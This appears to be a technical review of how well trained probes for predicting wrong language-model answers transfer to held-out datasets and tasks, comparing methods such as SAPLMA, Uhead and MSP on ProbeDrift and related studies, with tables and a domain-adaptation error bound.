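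Stacey and colleagues used SciQ, one of their test datasets, to choose between two versions of Hybrid Back-Off, their combination of SAPLMA and MSP. They disclose this and report the scores with and without SciQ. In the leave-one-out test, the chosen version averaged 0.61 on the three short-answer datasets, against 0.57 for MSP. Without SciQ, it averaged 0.59 and MSP stayed at 0.57, so its lead fell by half. The chosen version was still better than the rejected one, which scored only 0.51 on the other two datasets.

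A small number of held-out datasets is harder to fix. ProbeDrift uses up to 2,000 test answers per dataset, but the sample size for predicting performance on a new dataset is the number of datasets. SAPLMA's short-answer scores of 0.57, 0.48 and 0.32 have a standard deviation of 0.13, which divided by √3 gives a standard error of 0.07. With only three values, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from about 0.14 to 0.77. The three training sets share most of their datasets, so the scores are not independent and the interval is only a rough guide.

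Chance in training adds to the uncertainty. The random seed fixes choices such as a network's starting weights, and Stacey and colleagues used a single seed for their main results. When they trained the SciQ probe with five seeds, its leave-one-out score averaged 0.51, compared with 0.57 for the single seed, and had a standard deviation of 0.07. Averaging over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA reduced the standard deviation to 0.03. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. Repeating the training shows how much a result depends on chance, but not how the method would do on a dataset outside the pool.

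### Leaving out something other than a dataset

The same procedure works for any unit that divides the data into groups. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) left out the language model that wrote the answers. Their probe predicts whether an answer contains anything that the source documents don't support. It reads the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as that model processes the finished answer together with the question and documents, so it can score text from any generating model. An ordinary SAPLMA probe can't be tested this way because it reads the hidden states of the one model that produced the answer.

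They trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of human-annotated answers from six generating models. To see what happens with an unfamiliar generator, they retrained the probe without one of the six and compared it with a probe whose training data included that generator. They did this in three ways:

- In the simplest design, both probes had the same number of training examples. Leaving out the generator changed average AUROC by between +0.002 and +0.004, depending on the observer, so the probe did very slightly better without it.
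- All six generators had answered the same prompts, so the prompts used for testing were still in the training data with other models' answers. A second design removed those prompts as well. The average change was −0.003, and ranged from −0.018 to +0.013 across generators.
- Keeping the training set the same size also changes how many examples come from the other generators. A third design measured that side effect separately, at +0.001, and subtracted it. This left a change of +0.001, with an interval from −0.011 to +0.013.

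Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that an unseen generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02, but they do not claim that the drop is zero. All six generators date from 2023, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble later models. The held-out answers also came from the same benchmark, with the same tasks and annotation rules.

Changing the dataset had a much larger effect. Without further training, the RAGTruth probes did well on the question-answering part of HaluEval, another benchmark of unsupported answers, with AUROC between 0.84 and 0.94. On HaluEval's summaries they reached only 0.64 to 0.70, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's own summaries, even though their training data included summaries.

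## How does training on another task work as a test, and what does it measure?

A leave-one-out test removes one dataset from the training pool. A cross-task test also removes every other dataset with the same task, so a probe that will rank trivia answers trains only on summaries, for example. The procedure is:

1. Sort the datasets in the pool by task.
2. Choose a test dataset and remove every dataset that shares its task.
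3. Take a fixed number of graded answers from the remaining datasets, either from several of them or from only one.
4. Train the method on those answers and score it on the test dataset.

Stacey and colleagues run both forms in ProbeDrift:

| Test datasets | Training data, several datasets | Training data, one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, TriviaQA, CoQA, PubMedQA | 600 each from SamSum, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail | 1,800 from SamSum |
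| XSum, CNN/Daily Mail | 300 each from SciQ, MMLU, TriviaQA, CoQA, TruthfulQA and MedQUAD | 1,800 from MedQUAD |

A probe trained on one dataset can do well in training by relying on cues specific to that dataset. For example, a cue that marks bad summaries of SamSum's dialogues may be useless for news articles. Adding XSum and CNN/Daily Mail to the training data should make the probe rely less on that cue. The gap between the two forms of the test therefore gives some idea of how much varied training data helps when none of it comes from the test task.

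The one-dataset form also includes a control. SamSum is the different-task dataset for the question-answering tests and the same-task dataset for the two summarisation tests, while MedQUAD's roles are reversed. If a probe trained on SamSum did badly on SciQ only because SamSum makes poor training data, it should do badly on XSum too.

The weakness of the cross-task test is that it has only two training mixtures. All four question-answering datasets share one, and the two summarisation datasets share the other. In the leave-one-out test, each of the six test datasets has its own mixture. An unlucky draw of 1,800 summaries in the cross-task test would therefore affect all four question-answering scores, and averaging them would not remove the error. Training is also less stable. Over five random seeds on SciQ, the standard deviation of SAPLMA's PRR was 0.10, compared with 0.07 in the leave-one-out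 test.

### What changes along with the task

The first difference between tasks is the prompt. A language model reads a whole article or dialogue to write a summary, but only a sentence or two to answer a trivia question, so it relies on what it learned in training for the answer. Each token's hidden state depends on all the text before it, so the hidden states would differ between the two tasks even if the answers were identical.

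Answer length changes too. Answers average 2.1 words in ProbeDrift's three short-answer datasets and 37.5 words in its three long-answer datasets. SAPLMA averages the hidden states of an answer's tokens, and averages over more tokens vary less. If the hidden states of single tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of s, the average over n tokens would have a standard deviation of

s / √n

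That is 0.71s for two tokens and 0.16s for 37. Tokens in the same answer are not independent, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, the averages for trivia answers may still lie far outside the tight cluster of summary averages that a probe was trained on. Long answers also dilute errors, since one wrong word makes up half of a two-word answer but less than 3% of a 37-word summary.

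The share of wrong answers may differ between tasks, but the task is not necessarily the cause. The share also varies among question-answering datasets. It is five times as high on TriviaQA as on SciQ, with PubMedQA (10%) and CoQA (14%) in between. Stacey and colleagues consider right-or-wrong judgements less suitable for summaries, which are often partly right.

The meaning of "correct" can also change between tasks. A trivia answer is correct if it is true, while a summary is correct if it is faithful to its source. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text about a man who can now afford to buy his wife a Nubian goat. A summary stating that the Nubian goat is a British breed would be true, but the paper counts it as a hallucination because the text does not mention it. Conversely, a summary that repeats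 a false claim from its source is faithful.

This difference could even reverse what a pattern in the hidden states indicates. Suppose a pattern appears when the model recalls a fact from its training. On a trivia question, that would suggest the answer is correct, but in a summary it could mean that the model is adding something the article doesn't contain. A probe that had learned the pattern from summaries would then rank correct trivia answers below incorrect ones.

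The division between truth and faithfulness does not quite match the division between tasks, however. CoQA is a question-answering dataset, but its answers come from a passage in the prompt. ProbeDrift also grades summaries against a reference summary, not the article, so a faithful summary that selects different facts can score lower. In a small check, one of ProbeDrift's authors picked the better output in each of 50 pairs per dataset. AlignScore's agreement with those choices, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum. A probe trained on summaries may therefore be learning from noisier grades.

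### Earlier tests of transfer between tasks

CH-Wang and colleagues kept the meaning of "correct" roughly constant across three tasks. In each task, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters wrote from information in its prompt. It summarised a news article, replied to a chat message using a given fact, or described a restaurant from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked any words that the information did not support, and a majority vote determined the final labels. A probe used the hidden states of each response to predict whether it contained any unsupported words.

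They trained the probe on each task alone and on equal mixtures of two tasks, with the same amount of data each time. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are bad) and recall (the share of bad responses the probe flags). The last two columns come from their main experiment on the same tasks. "Random flags" means flagging responses at random at the rate that gives the best F1, and "sequence probability" is an unsupervised score adjusted for length.

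| Test task | Probe trained on the same task | Probe trained on one other task | Probe trained on both other tasks | Random flags | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 (chat), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Chat replies | 0.93 | 0.84 (news), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.86 | 0.06 (news), 0.71 (chat) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

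An F1 of 0.84 on chat replies sounds good, but bad replies are so common that flagging everything does nearly as well. If a share p of responses is bad, flagging all of them gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Annotators found unsupported words in 70% of the chat replies, which gives 0.82. For restaurant descriptions, the share was 54%, which gives 0.70, close to the transferred probe's 0.71.

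CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that their probes do not generalise across tasks. Their results on chat replies and restaurants support this, but those on news summaries support it less. There, a probe trained only on chat replies scored 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on news and far above random flags. The chat-trained probe was still only slightly better than sequence probability, which scored 0.64. This comparison somewhat favours sequence probability, because its cut-off was chosen to work best on other examples from the test task.

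The score of 0.06 is also hard to interpret. With 54% of restaurant descriptions bad, an F1 that low means the probe caught fewer than one in ten of them. The probe may have been unable to distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. Or it may have given nearly all of them scores below its cut-off, in which case the ranking might still have been useful. F1 can't separate these cases because it depends on the cut-off, but PRR or AUROC could.

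Comparison with an unsupervised score is central to *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, in which Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. The datasets include trivia, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film-review sentiment. Each probe is a logistic regression on a single hidden state taken from the answer itself. If the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for instance, the probe can use only the hidden state at "Hartford". This avoids averaging over answers of different lengths.

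They scored transfer with

max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

so that a probe whose ranking was reversed on the new dataset would also count as having found a signal. An AUROC of 0.3 becomes 0.7. Most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, which at first looked like evidence of a general signal for truth. But this measure can never fall below 0.5, so even a probe with random scores would usually land slightly above it.

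Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the score of their strongest unsupervised baseline, the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. (A logit is the raw score a language model gives a token before converting it into a probability.) Few transferred probes still beat the baseline. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Transfer from trivia to arithmetic also worked better than they could explain, but it did not work equally well in reverse.

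The baseline's AUROC varies a lot between datasets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.53 on WinoBias, a test of whether a model resolves pronouns by gender stereotype. Probes trained on the same datasets scored 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would beat the baseline on WinoBias but lose to it on TriviaQA.

Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset. This "oracle" selection should have helped the probes, but they still rarely beat the baseline, which makes the result stronger in one respect.

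Orgad and colleagues infer that the apparent transfer probably came from information already available in the logits. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's doesn't establish this, because both can score 0.70 while making different mistakes. If combining the two scores ranked answers better than the baseline alone, that would show that the probe had transferred information the baseline lacks. But the subtraction is the right comparison for someone choosing between the two methods, since the baseline needs no training.

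Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested a smaller change. They made an open-ended version of MMLU, which is normally multiple-choice, so that the language model has to write the answer itself. The subjects and required knowledge stay the same, so a failure to transfer between the two versions must come from the format, which includes the length of the answer.

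They compared two ways of using graded answers on six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The first was a probe like SAPLMA, which leaves the language model unchanged. The second fine-tuned a copy of the language model to predict whether an answer was correct, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of trainable weights. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended answers was harder than the reverse. In that harder direction, the probe did not generalise well, but the fine-tuned model did, and it even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended answers.

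One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so training on such answers doesn't expose the probe to differences in wording. Lucky guesses may also contribute, because a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the probe is then trained on guesses graded as correct. Testing in only one direction would have been misleading about how well the formats transfer.

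Fine-tuning succeeded where the probe failed, so a failed probe does not prove that transfer is impossible. A different probe might also have done better, since this one read the last layer and Stacey and colleagues later found that middle layers transfer better.

### What success and failure would show

If a probe trained only on summaries ranked trivia answers well, it must have learned something not specific to summaries. That would be stronger evidence of a general signal than a good leave-one-out score, since a leave-one-out probe may have learned from other trivia-like answers. But the signal could be the difficulty of the question, or the model's confidence in its wording, which MSP measures without any training, rather than the model's own knowledge of whether it is right. SAPLMA's cross-task scores on short answers in ProbeDrift are a partial success, well above chance but well below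 MSP.

Kapoor and colleagues ran two controls to help identify what a method has learned. In the first, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original grades. A fine-tuned model could then learn which questions the language model tends to get wrong, but not what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. It did about as well as the ordinary probe, though much worse than a model fine-tuned on the real answers. In the second, they trained a classifier on sentence embeddings, general-purpose numerical representations of text produced by a separate model. This classifier also matched the probe, without access to the language model's hidden states. Both controls used MMLU, but one could also run them across tasks. If sentence embeddings transferred from summaries to trivia as well as hidden states did, there would be little reason to think the probe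 had found an internal signal of truth.

Failure is harder to interpret because the hidden states for the test task may contain no information about correctness that a probe can use. Training a probe on the test task itself checks this, so an in-distribution score should accompany every cross-task score. If that probe also fails, the cross-task result is not evidence about transfer.

If the in-distribution probe succeeds, the two tasks may still have no signal in common. Or they may share one that the probe did not find because its training data contained an easier cue. Suppose a probe's input has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Feature s goes with correctness on both tasks and feature t only on the training task. If t predicts the training grades better, the probe might learn

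score = 0.2s + 0.8t

On the new task, t is only noise, and the correlation between the score and s is

0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.24

If s correlates with correctness at 0.5 on the new task, the probe's score correlates with it at only 0.12. The probe would look close to useless, although a probe that used s alone would work reasonably well.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for their results. Their probes may have fitted features specific to each task or dataset, in which case training on many tasks might help, because a cue that works on only one of them would lose its value. Alternatively, there may be no consistent signal. In their experiment, training on two tasks improved on training on the better of the two by at most 0.01, but two tasks may be too few. If training on ten tasks made a probe work on an eleventh, that would show that a shared signal exists. Another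 failure would make a shared signal less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

If one probe were trained on both tasks and did well on both, that would be weaker evidence of a shared signal. A neural network can learn to tell from the hidden states whether it has a summary or a trivia answer, and then apply a separate rule to each.

A difference in answer length could also cause a failure, even if the signal stays the same. Reading one token from the answer, as Orgad and colleagues do, reduces this problem when the answer has an obvious key word, but a summary may go wrong in several places. A more direct control would have the language model answer the same TriviaQA questions twice, once in a few words and once in a paragraph. A probe would then be trained on the paragraphs and tested on the short answers, so length would change greatly while the questions and the meaning of "correct" stayed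 the same. If this probe did as badly as one trained on summaries, length alone could explain the failure.

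## What happened when the same methods took both tests?

Stacey and colleagues tested eleven supervised methods, counting variants, in all five ProbeDrift settings, which include the leave-one-out test and the cross-task test. Both tests used the same six datasets, with 1,800 training examples each time and AlignScore as the correctness function. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from 2024 with about 8 and 9 billion parameters. Stacey and colleagues did not try larger models because the study already took over 10,000 hours of GPU time.

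### How the methods work

The methods differ mainly in which information they take from the language model. SAPLMA uses averaged hidden states. Stacey and colleagues tested it separately on the middle layer and the last layer. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes the last layer as the common choice.

Two other methods use attention. When a language model processes a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the new hidden state. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, conjectured that invented details are related to how much weight the model gives its source text compared with its own recent output. For each head they compute

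lookback ratio = A(prompt) / (A(prompt) + A(answer))

where A(prompt) is the average weight on a token of the prompt and A(answer) is the average weight on a token of the answer so far. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.75. A linear classifier predicts correctness from the ratios of all the heads, averaged over the answer. The method has little to work with when an answer is only two or three tokens long, since there is hardly any earlier output to look back on.

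Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) designed Uhead in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. It uses the raw attention weights from each token to the few tokens just before it, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. A small transformer (the same type of network as the language model) combines these inputs across the answer. Shelmanov and colleagues avoided hidden states because these "encode a lot of domain-specific information", which a probe might overfit. Uhead was originally a tool for checking single claims in a long text, but Stacey and colleagues applied it to whole answers, in versions with one and two transformer layers.

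SATMD, one of the density-based methods of Vazhentsev and colleagues, measures how far an answer lies from good answers:

1. Take one part of the training data, keep only the good answers, and record every token's hidden state at every layer.
2. For each layer, compute the average and the covariance matrix of these hidden states.
3. For each answer in the rest of the training data, measure every token's Mahalanobis distance from the average, then take the mean over the tokens. This gives one number per layer, or 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.
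4. Compress these numbers to ten and fit a linear regression that predicts the grade from them.

SATRMD subtracts a second distance, measured from a background collection of text, so a token that would be unusual in any text counts less against the answer.

The other four methods are hybrids that add MSP to SATMD or SATRMD. SATMD-MSP and SATRMD-MSP simply give the regression the sequence probability as an extra input. HUQ-SATMD and HUQ-SATRMD follow a rule. If the density-based uncertainty score is below a threshold, HUQ treats the answer as familiar and ranks it by MSP alone. Otherwise it uses

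U = (1 − α) × (rank by density score) + α × (rank by MSP)

HUQ sets the threshold and the weight α using part of the training data, so even the balance between the two scores depends on that data.

### Results on short answers

The table shows PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA. The cross-task column shows results after training on several datasets from the other task.

| Method | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Cross-task |
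|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| SATMD-MSP | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| SATRMD-MSP | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
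| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| MSP (no training) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Six of the eleven supervised methods beat MSP in-distribution. Only HUQ-SATMD beats it in the leave-one-out test, by 0.02, and none does in the cross-task test, where the best of them, SAPLMA on the middle layer, trails MSP by 0.22. The seven methods that don't use MSP average 0.50 in-distribution, 0.22 in the leave-one-out test and 0.06 in the cross-task test. The four hybrids, which do use it, average 0.56, 0.42 and 0.23.

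MSP was a hard baseline to beat, but unsupervised methods that need more compute would have been about as hard to beat. DegMat, which samples several answers, also scored 0.57 on these datasets with Llama. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that it increased running time by 350%.

In-distribution scores barely predict which methods will transfer. SAPLMA on the middle layer and both versions of Uhead tie at 0.63 in-distribution, but their cross-task scores are 0.35, 0.16 and −0.27. Across all eleven methods, in-distribution scores have a rank correlation of only 0.03 with cross-task scores and 0.13 with leave-one-out scores. The rank correlation between cross-task and leave-one-out scores is much higher, at 0.79. These correlations are rough because several methods share components, but they suggest that either shifted test would identify most of the weak methods. Some individual methods still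 have very different results on the two shifted tests.

The largest reversal involves HUQ-SATMD, the leave-one-out winner. It beat middle-layer SAPLMA by 0.59 to 0.46 in the leave-one-out test but lost to it by 0.22 to 0.35 in the cross-task test. The same happened with Gemma, where HUQ-SATMD won the leave-one-out test by 0.59 to 0.35 and lost the cross-task test by 0.10 to 0.30. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would therefore choose a different method depending on which test it was. With Gemma, MSP would have been better than either choice, with a score of 0.64.

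HUQ-SATMD's leave-one-out success probably comes mostly from MSP, since SATMD alone scored only 0.35. Yet the hybrid fell far below MSP in the cross-task test, probably because of its tuning. When the test data is trivia, HUQ sets its threshold and α on summaries, where MSP is nearly useless, so the tuning is likely to give MSP too little weight for trivia.

SAPLMA's lead in the cross-task test also depends on the training mixture. With Gemma, SATMD-MSP scored −0.18 after training on three summarisation datasets and 0.41 after training on SamSum alone. SATRMD-MSP trained on SamSum alone scored 0.52, well above SAPLMA's 0.21 but still below MSP. With Llama, both hybrids scored between 0.20 and 0.24 in both settings. It is therefore too early to call SAPLMA the best method for far shifts in general.

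### Results on long answers

On XSum, PubMedQA and the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, results were close to chance under every shift. Middle-layer SAPLMA averaged 0.32 in-distribution with both language models, so the hidden states contained usable information about the grades. Across the four shifted settings and both models, its average ranged from −0.05 to 0.12, and the four hybrids ranged from −0.15 to 0.12.

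MSP was no better here, with −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. Stacey and colleagues tried nine unsupervised methods, and the best averaged 0.10 with Llama and 0.07 with Gemma. They also tested probes that Obeso and colleagues built in 2025 specifically for long texts. Those probes were trained on a sample of 10,000 texts with labels for individual entities such as names and dates, and the training also adjusted the language model itself. The probes averaged −0.02.

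Changing the design of the probe did not help either. On PubMedQA, Stacey and colleagues tried eight layers, six ways of choosing tokens and six network designs. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, every leave-one-out score lay between −0.16 and 0.01. Some of the failure may come from the grading, because AlignScore's reliability on long answers is doubtful. But by this measure, none of the methods was robust on long answers, so neither test could identify one that was.

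### Gaps that appear only in the cross-task test

SAPLMA needs one list of numbers per answer, and there are several ways to get it. Stacey and colleagues compared them on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, a smaller set of datasets that they also used for their other design comparisons. These are the results for Llama:

| Hidden states used | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|
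| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| One random token of the answer | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average over the prompt's tokens | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The first two rows are almost identical except in the cross-task test, where averaging scores nearly twice as high as the last token. Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models, adding an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Falcon-7B and an instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B. Both options had a mean score of 0.27 in the leave-one-out test, but in the cross-task test averaging scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08.

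Averaging did better on all six models in the cross-task test, though only by 0.01 on Falcon. In the leave-one-out test, it did better on two models, worse on three and the same on one. Someone who ran only the leave-one-out test could reasonably have concluded that the choice made no difference.

The contrast is sharper for a randomly chosen token. With Llama, it scored 0.09 below the last token in the leave-one-out test but 0.08 above it in the cross-task test, so the last token's advantage on familiar data did not carry over to a new task.

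Hidden states and attention show the same pattern. Stacey and colleagues kept SAPLMA's network, changed only its inputs, and averaged the results over Llama and Gemma. In the leave-one-out test, hidden states from the middle layer scored 0.29 and attention to the previous token scored 0.28. In the cross-task test, hidden states scored 0.25 and attention scored 0.13. Lookback ratios and token probabilities were less effective alone.

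This is the opposite of what Shelmanov and colleagues expected when they chose attention over hidden states. In their own comparison, Uhead scored a PR-AUC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 58.2 with hidden states alone and 64.2 with attention and token probabilities. But they trained and validated on biographies, so that comparison shows which features work best on familiar data and doesn't measure transfer. Their worry about domain-specific information seems right for the last layer, whose hidden states scored −0.05 in the cross-task test, but wrong, or at least overstated, for the middle layer.

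### Gaps that appear only in the leave-one-out test

Whether subtracting the background distance helped depended on the test. In-distribution, SATRMD, which subtracts it, scored 0.47, and SATMD, which doesn't, scored 0.30. In the leave-one-out test, SATRMD scored only 0.17 and SATMD scored 0.35. In the cross-task test with Llama, both scored 0.21.

That example depends on how the test answers are graded, because SATRMD leads in the leave-one-out test under exact match or ROUGE-L. A comparison between SATMD and HUQ-SATMD is more reliable. In the cross-task test they score 0.21 and 0.22, so adding MSP by HUQ's rule appears not to help. In the leave-one-out test, it raises the score from 0.35 to 0.59. With the other two correctness functions, the leave-one-out gain is even larger, and the cross-task scores are still within 0.02 of each other.

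Two methods can also have similar cross-task scores when only one of them is useful in the leave-one-out test. Last-layer SAPLMA and Lookback Lens both look worthless in the cross-task test, with scores of −0.14 and −0.13, but in the leave-one-out test SAPLMA scored 0.26 and Lookback Lens scored 0.00. That difference matters to someone who can collect graded answers from several related datasets, although MSP is still the better choice on short answers.

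### Which layer to use

Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on the hidden states of every fourth layer, from early to late. The table gives averages over the six models and the same three datasets.

| Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
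| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Early layers do poorly in both shifted tests, while late layers are weak mainly in the cross-task test. Moving from the middle layer to the last lowers the score by 0.04 in-distribution, 0.06 in the leave-one-out test and 0.15 in the cross-task test. On Llama alone, the cross-task score drops from 0.30 to −0.10. A researcher who used the last layer and checked it only in-distribution would have no reason to suspect a problem.

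The leave-one-out average is highest eight layers after the middle, but the margin is too small to mean much. For individual models, the cross-task score was highest at the middle layer on both versions of Llama and on OLMo, four layers later on Gemma, and eight layers later on Falcon and Qwen. On Qwen, using the later layer instead of the middle one raised the leave-one-out score from 0.09 to 0.34 and the cross-task score from 0.03 to 0.20. The middle layer is a sensible default, but anyone adopting a new language model should compare several layers, using data other than the final test set.

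### Network design and linear probes

A more elaborate probe did not transfer better. Stacey and colleagues trained several designs on middle-layer hidden states and averaged the results over Llama and Gemma:

| Probe | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, standard (4 layers) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA, 2 layers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| SAPLMA, 5 layers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
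| Uhead's network, 1 layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Uhead's network, 2 layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, closed form | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, closed form with ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, closed form after compression | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The paper concludes that architecture makes little difference to robustness, except for some linear probes. This fits the leave-one-out column, where the non-linear probes all score within 0.07 of one another. It fits the cross-task column less well, because the two-layer version of Uhead's network gets only about half of SAPLMA's score. Still, nothing in the table beats SAPLMA by more than 0.02, so there is little sign that a more sophisticated network would solve the problem.

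The exception for linear probes depends on how one fits them. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient descent finds the weights by many small adjustments, and a probe fitted this way had the highest cross-task score in the table. The closed-form method instead solves for the weights in one step. In the usual least-squares formula they are

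w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀg

where X is a table with one row per training answer and one column per number in the hidden state, and g is the list of grades.

With 1,800 answers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the inverse in this formula doesn't exist. Infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training grades, and software typically picks the set with the smallest weights. This probe fits every training grade exactly, including the grader's mistakes. Gradient descent usually stops well before it fits the grades exactly. The two remedies in the table support this explanation, since a ridge penalty (which discourages large weights) and compression (which reduces the number of inputs) both improve the closed-form probe in all three tests.

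This may also have affected Lookback Lens. Chuang and colleagues fitted it by logistic regression, but Stacey and colleagues used ordinary linear regression so that it could learn from intermediate grades. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so the regression estimated 1,024 weights from 1,800 examples. That is enough data for a unique solution but not a stable one, so a different fitting method might have raised the score somewhat.

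More training data helped only a little. With Llama, quadrupling the training set to 7,200 examples raised middle-layer SAPLMA from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out test and from 0.30 to 0.32 in the cross-task test. Doubling the training set lowered the cross-task score from 0.30 to 0.17, so these results are noisy. Last-layer SAPLMA reached only 0.09 in the cross-task test with the largest training set, compared with 0.30 for the middle layer with a quarter of the data.

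### Newer and larger models

All six language models in the ProbeDrift study have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The two instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what most people use, had the lowest cross-task scores at the middle layer. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.11, compared with 0.30 for the original model, even though its in-distribution score was slightly higher. Two models are too few to show that instruction tuning caused the low scores, especially since the other one, Qwen, did much better at a later layer.

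Comparable tests on newer or larger models are scarce. *DUD* (2026) reports that a different kind of probe generalises well across datasets on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but these are again small models from 2024. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports AUROC close to 1 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both in-distribution and on other datasets. But its probe predicts whether a medical question is ambiguous, a property of the question that may be much easier to detect than a wrong answer.

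Chuang and colleagues provide one direct comparison of model sizes, using two Llama 2 models from 2023. They trained Lookback Lens on question answering and tested it on summaries, then did the reverse. When it scored fixed windows of eight tokens, AUROC was about 66% in both directions with the 7-billion-parameter model, and 60% and 61% with the 13-billion-parameter model. When the text was instead divided in advance into passages that were wholly right or wholly wrong, AUROC was between 82% and 85% for both sizes. Neither result suggests that transfer improves with size, but a comparison of 7 and 13 billion parameters is weak evidence about models many times larger.

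## Why do learned uncertainty estimates fail to transfer, and why is the far test not always the harder one?

A probe may score low after a shift because it learned its own training data badly, because the new answers are unlike the old ones, or because no single probe can do well on both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) combine these three causes in one inequality in *A theory of learning from different domains*.

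### A bound on the error after a shift

Suppose a probe h labels each answer right or wrong. Its training data comes from a distribution S and its test data from a distribution T. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of answers that the probe mislabels on the training and test distributions.
- d(S, T) measures how differently probes behave on the two distributions. Take any two probes of the same design and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The largest gap that any pair can produce is ½ d(S, T).
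- λ is the lowest combined error, on S plus on T, that one probe of this design could reach if it knew the grades on both.

The proof is short. Let h* be the probe that achieves λ.

1. If h mislabels a test answer, either h* mislabels it too or the two probes disagree about it. So the test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the test data.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement on the training data.
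3. Whenever they disagree on a training answer, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

For example, suppose two probes agree on 95% of summaries but on only 55% of trivia answers. The distance term is then at least 0.40, the gap between those two rates. Summaries give little basis for choosing between the probes, even though the choice matters much more on trivia. With a training error of 0.15 and a λ of 0.25, the bound is 0.80. The probe could therefore do worse than a coin toss, but the bound is only a ceiling and does not predict that it will. The bound also applies to errors at a fixed cut-off, whereas PRR depends on ranking.

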